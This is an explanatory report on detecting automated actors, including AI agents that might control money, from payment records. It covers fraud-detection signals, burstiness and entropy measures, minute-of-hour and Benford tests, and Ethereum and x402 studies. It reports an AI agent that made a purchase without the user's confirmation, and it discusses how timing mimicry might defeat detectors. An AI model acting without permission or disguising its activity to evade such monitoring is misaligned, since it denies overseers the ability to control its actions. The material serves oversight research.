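# Can machine-like transaction patterns reveal an AI that controls money?

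## How do payment firms tell a machine from a person?

Bot detection in payments uses the traces left by a payment or login to judge whether a person or software made it. Banks, card networks, online shops and payment processors do this chiefly to stop fraud, and companies that analyse public blockchains do something similar for cryptocurrency. An *automated actor* is any software that operates an account or wallet without a person making each move. Some are *bots*, which follow a fixed script and are what detection tools were originally developed to catch. Others are *AI agents*, in which a language model chooses each step based on the situation.

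Card testing shows those tools at work. A criminal who buys a list of stolen card numbers does not know which cards still work, because some have expired and owners have cancelled others. To find out, the criminal runs a script that goes through the cards one by one, either making a very small payment with each at an online shop or saving it there as a payment method. The criminal then spends with the working cards or resells them, since they are now worth more. Stripe's *Protect yourself from card testing*, a large payment processor's guide for merchants, lists the signs of such a script: a spike in failed payments, a matching spike in error messages from the payment system, and a run of small payments under nonsensical names and email addresses.

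Spotting a card-testing attack takes no subtle statistics, because a small shop that normally has a few declined cards a day suddenly has thousands. Stripe tracked a wave of these attacks between February and August 2022, and at the peak it blocked more than 20 million attempts a day. Its engineers still had to find a way to label card-testing payments before they could train a model on them, because the card networks don't supply such labels. More generally, someone has to decide which past payments a machine made before anyone can measure how well a detector finds them.

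### Crimes that run on volume

OWASP's *OAT-001 Carding*, an entry in the security foundation's catalogue of automated attacks, defines card testing as repeated payment authorisation attempts that check stolen card data in bulk. In a related attack called enumeration, a script guesses missing card details, such as the expiry date or security code, by trying them in online purchases. Visa's *Spring 2026 Biannual Threats Report* (2026) gives a 13% rise in the distinct enumeration attacks that its network blocked and a 16% fall in losses from enumeration. The rise in blocked attacks could mean more attacks or better blocking.

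Credential stuffing is the automated entry of stolen usernames and passwords into login forms. It works because people reuse passwords. Jmanico, Wetter and colleagues point out in *Credential stuffing* that an attacker can try the pairs stolen from one site on dozens or hundreds of others. A person could type in a few pairs, but not millions.

The result is often *account takeover*, in which someone other than the owner controls an existing account. Attackers also take over accounts by phishing or by hijacking a phone number. Automation matters most in the search for logins that work. Once the attacker has one, a person can carry out the theft by hand, so a stolen account may not be operated by a machine at all.

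In *mass account opening*, software fills in hundreds of sign-up forms. OWASP's *OAT-019 Account Creation* lists money laundering among the uses of these accounts, and Stripe's *New account fraud prevention tools* adds collecting welcome bonuses and evading spending limits. Each account is worth little and may not last, so the scheme is profitable only with many accounts.

In these crimes, a single attempt is worth almost nothing, so the attacker has to make a great many, and the volume reveals the attack. An AI system that controlled one well-funded account would not need to make so many attempts.

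### Three layers of evidence

*Transaction-level signals* are evidence from the transaction record, which lists each payment's time, amount and parties, and whether it succeeded. In *Beyond the password*, Ganiga gives the example of a J.P. Morgan system that monitors how fast payments follow one another, when they happen, how large they are and whether the account has paid the recipient before. Other transaction-level signals include suspiciously even gaps between payments and activity that never pauses for sleep.

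*Session-level signals* come from what a visitor does on a website or in an app between arriving and leaving. Stripe's *Advanced fraud detection* says that bots tend to move through a site and its checkout form much faster than people, and that fraudsters frequently paste card numbers instead of typing them. Stripe also looks at mouse activity and the time a shopper spends on each page. *Behavioural biometrics* goes further by measuring how someone types, moves and touches, to check who or what is operating a device. BioCatch, which sells this technology to banks, collects more than 3,000 data points as people use their bank's website or app, according to The Paypers' *BioCatch launches AiRE to detect AI agents*. In BioCatch's own data, close to half of the AI agent activity it detected took place at account opening, when there is no payment record to examine yet.

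The third layer is the device and its network connection. Stripe's *Identity risk scoring* mentions "headless" browsers, which run without a visible window, and combinations of technical attributes that no real consumer device has. An internet address can also count against a visitor if it belongs to a data centre or an anonymising service. Fifty sign-ups within an hour from the same small block of addresses is a signal in itself.

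No firm has all three layers for every payment.

| Who is looking | Transaction record | Session | Device and network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchant and its payment processor | Payments at that shop; for the processor, at all the shops it serves | The shop's own pages | The shopper's device |
| Card network | Card payments across merchants and banks | Little or nothing | What merchants pass on |
| Account bank (the payer's) | The customer's history at that bank | Its own app and website only | Its own app and website; basic data for some card purchases |
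| Receiving bank | Money coming in, and what the recipient does with it | The recipient's sessions only | The recipient's devices only |
| Anyone reading a public blockchain | Times, amounts and addresses, without names | Nothing | Nothing |

The merchant and its payment processor see the most detail about a single purchase but little beyond it. Stripe, a processor, limits its activity data to one session on one site, so it does not follow a shopper's mouse from one shop to the next. A card network can see payments across many shops. If a script spreads its attempts over a thousand shops, each shop sees one declined card and has no reason to worry, while the network sees the whole series. Visa maintains that no single institution could find such patterns alone. Networks share some of what they find with the bank that holds the account. Mastercard's *Decision Intelligence* sends the bank a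 risk score inside the authorisation message, the electronic request to approve a payment. If the purchase goes through 3D Secure, a procedure that lets the bank check the cardholder during an online payment, the bank also gets basic information about the device.

In *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, Marino and Juels (2025) note that blockchains make the amount and both addresses of every transaction public, but the addresses stand for key pairs, not known people. An analyst therefore has an unusually complete record of transactions but no data on how anyone typed.

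The same gap occurs in ordinary finance when a payment arrives through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which programs send instructions to one another. Sometimes a shopper typed and clicked, but the merchant's server did not forward the data. In other cases software composed the payment, so there was no typing to record. Stripe's *Risk factors recommendations* estimates that device and activity data, which the processor lacks in both cases, improve the company's fraud model by 36%, compared with 12% for the internet address and 11% for the customer's email. These are the company's own estimates for fraud in general, so they are only a rough guide to how much the data help distinguish software from people.

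### From signals to a decision

A fraud system combines its signals into one number. Stripe's system, Radar, weighs more than 1,000 characteristics of a payment in under 100 milliseconds, according to *How we built it*, a Stripe engineer's account from about 2023. Radar then gives the payment a score from 0 to 99. By default, a score of 65 or above means elevated risk and 75 or above means high risk, according to Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*.

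The threshold then determines whether the system allows the payment, blocks it, queues it for human review, or asks the payer for further proof, for instance through 3D Secure. By default, Radar blocks high-risk payments and allows elevated-risk ones. Merchants can add their own rules. Stripe's *Fraud prevention rules* gives the example of manually reviewing every payment over $1,000 from a prepaid card.

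Choosing a detector's threshold means balancing the risk of mistaking people for software against the risk of missing software. Suppose a detector scores nine accounts for how machine-like they look. Software runs four of them, with scores of 92, 81, 70 and 40. People run the other five, with scores of 78, 68, 35, 20 and 10.

With the threshold at 75, the detector flags two of the four machines. Its *true positive rate*, the share of machines it catches, is 50%. It also flags one of the five people, so its *false positive rate*, the share of genuine human customers it wrongly flags as machines, is 20%. Lower the threshold to 65 and the detector catches three machines (75%) but wrongly flags two people (40%). In the notation of *Performance metrics*, a chapter on fraud classifiers, with T for the score, t for the threshold and Y = 1 for the thing sought:

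TPR(t) = P(T > t | Y = 1)

FPR(t) = P(T > t | Y = 0)

A third measure, the *AUC* (area under the curve), needs no chosen threshold. It is the chance that the detector scores a random machine above a random human. Four machines and five people make 20 pairs. The machines with scores of 92 and 81 score above all five people, the one with 70 above four, and the one with 40 above three. The machine therefore scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, giving an AUC of 0.85. Guessing would give 0.5 and a perfect detector 1. The AUC is useful for comparing detectors, but it averages over every possible threshold, including many that no bank would accept. A detector with a high AUC can still miss most machines at a threshold strict enough to rarely flag human customers.

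Radar's error rate gives a sense of how strict that setting has to be. Stripe says Radar wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments, a rate that counts good payments mistaken for fraud, not people mistaken for machines. Since about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, even this low rate means Radar blocks roughly one good payment for every fraudulent one attempted. Stripe also alters the reported score of a small subset of payments to check how the model is doing, presumably because it can't observe whether a blocked payment would have turned out to be legitimate.

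### Whether, whose and why

Payment firms built these tools to catch scripted crime, and some people now propose using them to warn of an AI system that moves money without permission. Marino and Juels want researchers to extend existing blockchain fraud detection to harmful behaviour by AI agents. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, written in a personal capacity on a blog for Bank of England staff, Denton (2025) suggests flagging unusual payments by agents and, in the extreme case, cutting an agent off from the payment system. The idea has some urgency because the number of servers that let AI agents make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026, according to a count in *How are AI agents used?* (2026).

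Detecting an AI would not always be enough to control it. Denton argues that an AI system needs the regulated financial system to act at any significant scale, and that even one with cryptocurrency must use exchanges to convert it into ordinary money. Marino and Juels are less confident because nobody can freeze an account on the blockchain itself, and some exchanges enforce identity checks poorly.

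The signals may not appear at all. *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026) draws on 14 expert interviews to list twelve traces that an AI outside human control might leave. It rates only one of them, activity at a non-human pace, as having low detection value, with the remark "easily mimicked". *Mimicry* here means an automated actor's attempt to make its behaviour look human. The rating is a judgement, since the authors had no confirmed case to test it on. It also covers only pace, and it is unclear whether a capable AI could make its other signals look human as easily.

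The answer depends on what the detector has to find, and discussions often confuse three tasks. One is spotting a machine. For years that was nearly the same as spotting a criminal, and many banks still treat it that way. "If it thinks it's a bot, it's going to block the transaction," Sheryl Shinn, chief information officer of Hometown Financial Group, told Banker & Tradesman. There have always been exceptions. Stripe, for example, warns merchants that their own software can look like card testing if it retries failed payments too often. Such exceptions are becoming common as customers use AI agents to shop.

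Telling whether a machine is acting for the customer is a separate problem, because it requires knowing who gave permission. A bank can learn this from a device it already recognises, or from a *declared agent*, which identifies itself to the site or bank it deals with. Behaviour alone is a poor guide to permission. "Personal and malicious agents can look very similar," says Pedro Barata of the fraud-prevention firm Feedzai, in Biometric Update's *Feedzai adds AI agent detection to digital banking fraud prevention*. He has a product to sell, but his point is sound, because the same agent software may click in the same way for its owner and for a thief.

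Harmful intent is even harder to detect, and it need not involve a machine. In many scams, a fraudster persuades the real customer to make the payment by hand on their usual phone. Visa identified nearly $1 billion in attempted fraud of this kind in the second half of 2025, and a perfect machine detector would have allowed every payment that customers made themselves.

An AI that acts without permission can go undetected even when a firm performs all three tasks. Denton recalls a Washington Post journalist whose agent, OpenAI's Operator, spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him to confirm. A detector could have shown that software was at the checkout, and the bank could have shown that the software belonged to the customer. No thief was involved, and the only problem was that the journalist had not agreed to the payment.

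## What makes machine timing and amounts look different?

Every payment leaves a record of its time and amount, even when nobody can see the device behind it. Analysts usually start with the *inter-event time*, the gap between one action and the next by the same account. An account that pays at 9:00, 9:20 and 11:00 has gaps of 20 and 100 minutes. Most research on these gaps uses emails, social media posts and Wikipedia edits because bank records are hard to get. People may time their payments differently from these other activities.

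### Schedules, chance and people

A script that pays once an hour produces identical gaps. A *Poisson process*, the standard mathematical model of events that happen at random, produces varied ones. Every minute has the same small chance of a payment, whatever happened before. If payments come once an hour on average and the last one was three hours ago, the expected wait for the next is still an hour, which is why statisticians call the process memoryless. The gaps follow an exponential distribution. With τ for the gap and λ for the average number of payments per hour:

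P(τ) = λe^(−λτ)

Very long gaps almost never happen under this formula. At an average of one payment an hour, only about one gap in 22,000 lasts more than ten hours.

Engineers long used Poisson processes as a model of people, for example to work out how many phone lines an office needed. But people tend to answer six emails in a row and then none until after lunch. *Burstiness* is this tendency to act in clusters with long pauses in between. The usual measure is

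B = (σ − μ) / (σ + μ)

where μ is the average gap and σ is the standard deviation, which shows how much the gaps vary. On a fixed schedule σ is zero, so B = −1. In a Poisson process σ equals μ, so B = 0. When a few gaps are far longer than the rest, σ exceeds μ and B rises towards 1.

Suppose someone makes six payments, with gaps of 2, 3, 1, 2 and 292 minutes. The average gap is 60 minutes, the same as for an hourly script, but σ is 116 minutes and B is 0.32. That seems low for such an uneven record. The trouble is that five gaps can never give a B above 0.33, however uneven they are. Kim and Jo (2016), in *Measuring burstiness for finite event sequences*, proposed a correction for short records. For n events it is

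Bₙ = (√(n+1)·σ − √(n−1)·μ) / ((√(n+1) − 2)·σ + √(n−1)·μ)

With the correction, the six payments score 0.83. Anyone comparing a quiet bank account with a busy one needs the corrected score, since otherwise the quiet account can look more machine-like just because it has fewer payments.

*Measuring and Modeling Bursty Human Phenomena* (Karsai and Jo, 2024) gives a B of about 0.91 for one of the most active editors of the English Wikipedia, based on 1.1 million edits. *Burstiness of human physical activities and their characterization* (2022) gives values for everyday activities from 0.53 for housework to 0.68 for rest. All of these values are well above zero, but they aren't benchmarks for payments.

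A high B does not prove that a person is at work. *Detecting Automation of Twitter Accounts* (Chu, Gianvecchio and colleagues, 2012) compared people with bots and found that the bots posted in denser bursts. A card-testing script that tries 1,000 cards in ten minutes and then sits idle for a week would also have a very high B.

B also doesn't depend on the order of the gaps. Karsai and Jo describe two measures that do. One is the correlation between each gap and the next, which was close to zero (0.017) for the Wikipedia editor. The other is the number of actions in each burst, where a burst is a run of actions with no gap longer than, say, half an hour. If the gaps were independent, bursts with very many actions would be exponentially rare, but the editor's record had many more of them than that.

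### Why people leave such long gaps

Long gaps are much more common in human records than in a Poisson process, a pattern called a *heavy tail*. The distribution often resembles a *power law*, in which the frequency of a gap of length τ is proportional to τ^(−α). For the Wikipedia editor, α was 1.77, so a ten-minute gap was about 59 times rarer than a one-minute gap, and the same ratio held between ten hours and one hour. In a Poisson process, a gap of ten times the average is about 8,000 times rarer than an average one, and a gap of 100 times the average is practically impossible.

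Researchers have disagreed about the cause since the 2000s. The dispute matters for detection because it concerns what an analyst can still look for after accounting for sleep and office hours.

The physicist Albert-László Barabási attributes the heavy tail to the way people set priorities. *Modeling bursts and heavy tails in human dynamics*, a paper he co-wrote with Vázquez, Oliveira and others, develops the idea with a to-do list. Each task has a priority. The person almost always does the most important task, then replaces it with a new one that has a random priority. Most new tasks therefore get done quickly, while an unimportant one can wait a very long time. The waiting times follow a power law with α = 1 if the list has a fixed length. If the list can grow without limit and tasks arrive about as fast as the person finishes them, α is 3/2. When the person picks tasks at random instead,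 the heavy tail disappears.

Vázquez and colleagues' data include a record close to a payment history, with 54,374 trades by one stockbroker between 1999 and 2003. The gaps between trades had a heavy tail with α of about 1.3, up to a cut-off beyond which long gaps became rare. Sleep can't have produced that tail, because they left out the gaps between one trading day and the next. A weakness of the model is that it predicts how long a task waits, while a transaction record shows the time between actions, and the two need not have the same distribution.

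Malmgren, Stouffer and colleagues (2008), in *A Poissonian explanation for heavy tails in e-mail communication*, argued that no priorities are necessary. In their model, a person starts an email session at random, but at a rate that depends on the time of day and the day of the week:

ρ(t) = N_w · p_d(t) · p_w(t)

Here N_w is the average number of sessions a week, and p_d and p_w describe how session starts vary over the day and the week. Each session start is followed by more emails at a fast, constant average rate. Every part of the model is a Poisson process, and the heavy tail comes from mixing short gaps inside sessions with long gaps between them.

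Malmgren and colleagues tested their model on 394 email accounts at a European university. At the usual 5% significance level, the test rejected their model for one account and a simple power law for 344. The power law predicted too few gaps of 16 to 32 hours, roughly the time between one working day's emails and the next day's. Their model was much more flexible because they estimated the daily and weekly pattern separately for each account, but their test accounted for that.

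Later work has found that daily and weekly cycles don't fully explain the gaps between people's actions. *Stationarity of the inter-event power-law distributions* (Gandica, Carvalho and colleagues, 2016) reports that when Jo and colleagues removed these cycles from mobile phone records in 2012, much the same gaps remained. Gandica and colleagues found that the chance of a very active Wikipedia editor starting work depended heavily on the hour, but the distribution of the time to the next edit did not. They only counted gaps of up to seven hours, so their result is about waking behaviour.

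*Understanding the Heavy Tailed Dynamics in Human Behavior* (Ross and Jones, 2015) is the most direct test. If Malmgren and colleagues are right, the gaps within a burst should follow an exponential distribution. Among 10,000 Twitter users, the exponential gave the best fit for only 13%, and two distributions that allow heavier tails fitted the rest better. Ross and Jones concluded that daily rhythms and bursts explain only part of the heavy tail, which seems the fairest reading of the evidence so far. This also means that a person's timing differs from chance even within a single burst.

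### Day and night

Most of Ross and Jones's users had a daily rhythm, and the four whose records they plotted were usually inactive for about eight hours a day, presumably while asleep. There are two simple ways to look for this in a payment record. *Hour-of-day entropy* measures how evenly payments fall across the 24 hours. With p_h for the share of payments in hour h:

H = −Σ p_h log₂ p_h

H is 0 if every payment falls in the same hour, and reaches its maximum of log₂ 24, or 4.58 bits, if all 24 hours have equal shares of the payments. A person who pays evenly throughout a 16-hour waking day has an H of 4 bits, and an office that pays evenly over eight hours has an H of 3. The measure needs plenty of data, because H for ten payments can't exceed log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, even if a script makes them around the clock.

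Entropy does not depend on which hours are next to each other. An account that is silent for eight scattered hours gets the same score as one that is silent from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. The *longest daily gap* distinguishes them. It is about eight hours for a typical sleeper and one hour for an hourly script. This measure is useless on a quiet account, since two payments a day always leave a gap of at least 12 hours. For such an account, an analyst can combine several weeks of payments and check whether some hours of the day always stay empty.

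Night-shift workers don't cause problems for either measure, because they still sleep at some point. A couple who share an account and work opposite shifts might, and so might a company with offices on two continents. Bots don't always run all night. Those Chu and colleagues studied were nearly as active at night as during the day and kept running at weekends, but some had a setting that limited them to certain hours.

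### The minute of the hour

People often choose the hour when they do something, but they rarely choose the minute unless they have an appointment. Scheduling software usually runs at a set minute. A simple test is therefore to count how many payments fall in each of the 60 minutes of the hour, regardless of which hour it is. In 2011, Zhang and Paxson used timing this way to look for automation on Twitter. Their study covered 106,573 accounts, according to *Discovery and classification of Twitter bots* (Shevtsov, Antonakaki and colleagues, 2020).

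Take an account with 240 payments, 60 of them in minute zero, the first minute of the hour. If the minutes were random, each would have about four payments. The chi-square statistic adds up how far the observed counts O are from the expected counts E:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

Minute zero contributes (60 − 4)² / 4 = 784. The other 180 payments average 3.05 a minute. Even if they were spread equally across the remaining 59 minutes, they would add another 13, bringing the total to about 797. If payments fell in random minutes, the total would exceed 87 only 1% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

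Activity can also be too even. A script that paid every 61 minutes would make each payment one minute later in the hour than the last. After 240 payments, it would have used every minute exactly four times, which is more even than a person's payments would be, and χ² would be zero. An analyst who looks only for high values would miss the script, but random minutes give an average χ² of 59, and a value below about 37 is as unlikely as one above 87.

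The calculation assumes that payments are independent, but people's payments often aren't. Someone who pays five bills in two minutes puts five payments into two or three neighbouring minutes, which raises χ² even when no software is involved. Counting each burst as one payment avoids this problem. With only 40 payments, the expected count is less than one per minute, so it makes more sense to count in five-minute blocks.

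The test can expose a schedule even when the daily rhythm looks normal. In *Five Incidents, One Theme* (2013), spam on Twitter peaked at the same hours as genuine posts but spiked at 5 or 15 minutes past the hour. Such spikes are good evidence of a scheduler but no evidence of bad intent, because plenty of innocent activity has them too. For example, the scheduling tool Hootsuite only let its users pick five-minute marks, according to Adweek's *Here's Why You Should Avoid Tweeting At Certain Times Each Hour*.

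More precise timestamps can reveal patterns that don't show up in the minute of the hour. *Tampering with Twitter's Sample API* describes a test in which a script posted every 42 seconds for several hours. That interval doesn't favour any minute of the hour in the long run, but most of the posts fell within a narrow range of milliseconds within the second. Payment records are often less precise. A bank may record when it processed a batch of payments rather than when customers sent them, which makes a whole batch of human payments look simultaneous. A Bitcoin transaction carries the time of its block, and blocks are about ten minutes apart on average, so the minute of the hour means little.

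### Amounts

Amounts are usually less revealing than times because someone other than the payer, such as a shop or a landlord, often sets them. When people do choose an amount, they tend to pick round numbers, such as $50 for a birthday or $200 from a cash machine. A program that converts a dollar price into cryptocurrency, or moves whatever remains after fees, is more likely to send something like 0.0738216. A shortage of round numbers is therefore weak evidence of software, and it isn't evidence at all if the account mostly pays shop prices.

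Fixed scripts often send the same amount repeatedly, so another simple measure is the share of payments that exactly repeat an earlier amount. Rent and subscriptions repeat too, so the analyst has to check who received the money. For example, twelve payments of $950 to a landlord are a year's rent, but 200 payments of $1 to 200 different shops are hard to explain without a script.

*Benford's law* concerns the first digit. In many large collections of numbers, the share that begin with digit d is

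P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, about 30.1% of numbers begin with 1 and only 4.6% with 9. For example, a sum that grows by a steady percentage has to double to get from 100 to 200 but needs only another 11% to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends much longer starting with a 1 than with a 9. If a program picks whole-dollar amounts at random between $1 and $999, each digit leads about 11.1% of the time. For 240 payments split evenly among the nine leading digits, a test against Benford's law would give a χ² of about 96, compared with a 1% critical value of about 20.

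Benford's law only works for amounts that range over several powers of ten and have no tight limits. Someone whose grocery bills run from $40 to $90 never makes a payment that begins with 1, and a $9.99 subscription always begins with 9. So an ordinary customer can easily fail the test, and a program that pays genuine invoices may pass it. The law is better suited to a large pool of payments from many sources than to a single account.

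### An early test on Twitter

In *Scaling-Laws of Human Broadcast Communication*, Tavares and Faisal (2013) tried to classify Twitter accounts using only the timing of their tweets. They hand-picked personal accounts, accounts managed by large companies, and bots from online lists. For each group, they measured how often each gap between tweets occurred and how tweets were distributed over the day. Their program then calculated how probable the timing of an account's tweets would be for each group and chose the most probable group.

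The program was right 83.1% of the time when telling personal accounts from company ones, with no bots in the test. With bots as a third group, accuracy was 73.1%, or 75.8% when the program was trained on 70% of the accounts and tested on the rest. Guessing among the three groups would have been right about a third of the time. The three-way test had only 67 accounts in each group, and all of the bots are now more than a decade old, so the figures are mainly of historical interest.

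The hour of the day alone gave 70.6% accuracy in the three-way test, compared with 54.2% for the gaps. Personal accounts were busiest in the evening and company accounts during office hours, while bots either tweeted evenly all day or had sharp peaks at one or a few hours. The gaps had heavy tails in all three groups, including the bots. This may partly be an effect of pooling, because a mixture of fast and slow bots can have a heavy tail even if no single bot does.

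Imperial College London, where both researchers worked, announced that the automated accounts were "more random than humans" in their timing. It said this was because programmed activity varies widely from bot to bot and often responds to outside events.

### Random is not human

Adding random delays to a program is not enough to make its timing look human. If the gaps between an hourly script's transactions are equally likely to be anything from 50 to 70 minutes, the burstiness formula gives a B of −0.82, still close to the −1 of a perfectly regular script. Even if the gaps range evenly from zero to two hours, B only reaches −0.27. Random delays of this kind vary the gaps around an average, whereas human records have many very short gaps and a few very long ones.

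*Humans and Bots in Internet Chat* (Gianvecchio, Xie and colleagues, 2011) describes bots like this in Yahoo chat rooms in 2007. Some waited 40, 64 or 88 seconds between messages, and others waited a random time between 45 and 125 seconds. B works out to −0.57 for the random waits. The gaps between people's messages in the same chat rooms had a heavy tail.

Gianvecchio and colleagues measured the entropy, or unpredictability, of the gaps between messages. They set the threshold so that each test would wrongly flag about 1% of people. With samples of 100 messages, the timing tests caught every bot that used a random timer, except in one month's data, where one test caught 72% of them. The bots that month had delays in a range close to people's. Bots that replied to people's messages mostly passed the timing tests because people were in effect setting their pace.

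A Poisson process is more irregular than any of these timers, but it doesn't look human either. The table compares a person who sleeps for eight hours with four kinds of software that make about one payment an hour.

| Pattern | Burstiness B | Hour-of-day entropy | Longest daily gap | Minutes of the hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every hour, on the hour | −1 | 4.58 bits | 1 hour | All in minute zero |
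| Every 61 minutes | −1 | About 4.58 bits | About 1 hour | Too even |
| Random gaps of 0 to 2 hours | −0.27 | About 4.58 bits | Under 2 hours | Roughly even |
| Poisson process | 0 | About 4.58 bits | Nearly 4 hours on average | Roughly even |
| Person | Above 0 | About 4 bits or less | About 8 hours | Roughly even, apart from bursts |

A Poisson process spreads payments realistically across the minutes of the hour, but it continues through the night and produces too few bursts. An analyst would need a fairly long record to be sure of this, because a few dozen payments can have an unusual B by chance. How well such measures work on real payments, and whether more elaborate randomness could defeat them, are separate questions.

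Randomly timed actions can still show an obvious sign of software. In *Random probability tweets* (2014), Cook says he scheduled the posts on his probability Twitter account as a Poisson process averaging two a day. His scheduling software rounded the times down to multiples of five minutes. If he had continued for 240 posts, all of them would have fallen in 12 of the 60 minutes of the hour, giving a χ² of at least 960 against an even spread.

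## How well do transaction records separate bots from people?

The most detailed public tests of timing and amounts in real payments use blockchains, where anyone can download the transactions and check the labels. In an early benchmark, Niedermayer, Saggese and Haslhofer trained a program to tell automated addresses from those people operate by hand (*Detecting Financial Bots on the Ethereum Blockchain*, 2024).

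### 270 Ethereum addresses

Niedermayer and colleagues took 100,000 consecutive Ethereum blocks (batches of transactions) from September 2022, about two weeks of activity, and labelled all 270 addresses that sent a transaction in the last two blocks as bot or human. They defined a bot broadly, as any address from which software had sent at least one transaction without human oversight. Two annotators worked independently, using information on the web, blockchain search sites, and statistics and graphs of each address's activity. A third annotator settled their 31 disagreements, and the final count was 137 bots and 133 humans.

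The two annotators agreed on 239 addresses, or 88.5%. Two people who labelled half the addresses as bots at random would agree about 50% of the time, so the usual measure of agreement, Cohen's kappa, corrects for chance. With p_o for the observed agreement and p_e for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.885 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.77

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. By convention, 0.77 is substantial agreement, but two careful people still disagreed on about one address in nine.

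The program used 83 features of each address, including hour-of-day entropy, the fit to Benford's law and the share of round amounts. One new feature, "sleepiness", resembles the longest daily gap but uses two-day windows, which are less likely to split someone's night, and averages the results. Other features described the fees Ethereum users pay for gas, the computation their transactions need. Users can offer a higher price to get a transaction processed sooner.

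The best-known of the three models tested, a random forest, combines the votes of 400 decision trees. It matched the annotators' labels for 83% of addresses that were not in its training data, with a confidence interval from 77% to 88%. The other two models did about as well. Labeling every address a bot would have been right 51% of the time.

The random forest flagged 77% of the bots, and 87% of the addresses it flagged were bots. These figures imply that it also flagged about 16 of the 133 humans, a false positive rate of about 12%. That may be accurate enough to estimate how much of Ethereum's traffic is automated, but a bank that froze accounts on this evidence would lock out about one in eight human customers.

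Hour-of-day entropy influenced the model most, and activity spread evenly across the day suggested a bot. The rest of the top five features were the number of transactions per block, transaction frequency while the address was active, the highest gas price the address had paid, and sleepiness. Benford's law and round amounts were not in the top five, which fits the general pattern that transaction times are more informative than amounts.

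Niedermayer and colleagues acknowledge that very busy addresses are overrepresented in their sample. An address that sends 1,000 transactions over 100,000 blocks has about a 2% chance of appearing in the last two of those blocks, while one that sends ten has a 0.02% chance. So we can't conclude from the study that half of all Ethereum addresses are bots, and we can learn little from it about accounts that make a few payments a week.

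Many of the bots were also easy to spot. When the researchers grouped addresses by their features without using the labels, two groups contained about 77 of the 137 bots. Most of those bots seem to have been wallets that cryptocurrency exchanges use to handle customers' money. An exchange has no reason to make such a wallet look human, so the 83% doesn't measure how well the method detects software that tries to look human.

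### When regularity decides the label

Nobody knows for certain who operated the 270 addresses. If an annotator labeled an address a bot because its graph showed activity around the clock, a model that measures the same pattern will label it a bot too. The model's accuracy then partly reflects how well it reproduces the annotators' rule.

Suppose software runs 100 accounts and people run another 100. Sixty of the automated accounts pay at regular times and 40 pay irregularly. The annotators recognise only the regular ones, so they label 60 accounts as bots and 140 as human. A detector that flags regular timing will match every label and score 100%, even though it has judged only 160 of the 200 accounts correctly and caught 60% of the automated ones. The score doesn't count the 40 it missed as errors because the annotators also labelled them human, and these are the automated accounts that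 behave most like people.

In an older study, *Detecting Bot Activity in the Ethereum Blockchain Network*, Zwang, Somin and colleagues (2018) relied entirely on regularity. They pooled the gaps between consecutive transactions for all Ethereum wallets. The gaps roughly followed a power law, but there were spikes at exactly 24 hours, 48 hours and so on. They assumed that bots had made the transactions in the spikes, noting that many also shared an amount or a recipient. That is probably right, since many came from mining pools, which pay out their members' earnings on a schedule. But without independent labels, they could not count the bots with irregular timing or tell what share of all bots they had found.

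Random mistakes in the labels can also make a detector look worse than it is, because some of its correct answers are counted as errors. The Ethereum annotators disagreed with each other on 11% of addresses, so a model that agreed with the final labels 83% of the time may be close to the limit of what those labels can measure.

One way to avoid judging by regularity is to label addresses by what their transactions do. Niedermayer and colleagues did this in a second test, using a program that recognises three automated trading strategies. One is the sandwich attack, in which a bot buys just before someone else's large purchase and sells just afterwards at the higher price. They took 111 addresses for each strategy and 111 that used none of them. The random forest classified 77% correctly, compared with 25% for guessing, and the most useful features were now gas limits rather than timing. These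 labels are also limited, because they cover only strategies the program knows, and the fourth group mixed people with other kinds of bot.

### A census of payments by AI agents

The largest recent study, *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), bases its labels on the flow of money. It examines x402, a protocol that lets AI agents and other software pay for online services. When a program requests data from a website, for example, the site replies with a price. The program signs an authorisation to pay in USDC, a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. An intermediary called a facilitator then submits the payment to a blockchain and covers the network fee.

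The census counted 136.7 million x402 payments on Base, a blockchain built on Ethereum, in the 280 days to June 23, 2026. They totaled $44.1 million, or about 32 cents each. Anyone with a few wallets can inflate such counts by sending money back and forth at almost no cost, since the facilitator pays the fee. Doing so can raise a service's place in public rankings, which list services by number of completed payments. People have still cited such counts as evidence that AI agents are already trading on a large scale.

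Ling and colleagues therefore sorted the payments into three classes. They classed 21.2% as *fictitious* because a wallet paid itself or the money provably never left a closed group of wallets. Another 63.8% were *internal* payments, where payer and recipient belonged to the same linked cluster of wallets but some money left the cluster. The remaining 15.0% went to a recipient outside any cluster the researchers could identify.

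They then compared when payers in different groups were active, using a measure called *hour-of-day amplitude*. Imagine a clock face with 24 hours on which each payment is an arrow of length one, pointing to the time it was made. The amplitude is twice the length of the average arrow. For N payments, with θ_j for the angle of payment j:

A = (2/N) · √((Σ cos θ_j)² + (Σ sin θ_j)²)

A is 0 if payments are spread evenly around the clock, because the arrows cancel, and 2 if they all happen at the same time of day. Someone who pays evenly throughout a 16-hour waking day scores 0.83, and an office that pays evenly over eight hours scores 1.65. The payer's time zone doesn't affect A, because it turns all the arrows by the same angle.

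The census calculated amplitudes only for payers with at least 50 payments. Some minimum is necessary because a short record can appear rhythmic by chance. Ten payments at random times have an average amplitude of about 0.56, compared with about 0.25 for 50 payments.

| Payers | Median amplitude | Active on only one day | Median time from first to last payment | Of those active over one week, share lasting over four |
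|---|---|---|---|---|
| Of advertised services with no known operator link | 0.79 | 6.1% | 16 days | 59% |
| In linked clusters (internal payments) | 0.12 | 2.1% | 48 days | 80% |
| Making fictitious payments | 0.08 | 2.1% | 220 days | 94% |

The first group is payers who used services listed in a public catalogue and had no identifiable link to an operator (someone who controls a cluster of wallets). Their median amplitude was close to what an ordinary waking day would produce. The other two groups were active almost evenly around the clock. Amplitude separated the first group from the fictitious payers with an AUC of 0.85 and from the linked clusters with an AUC of 0.78.

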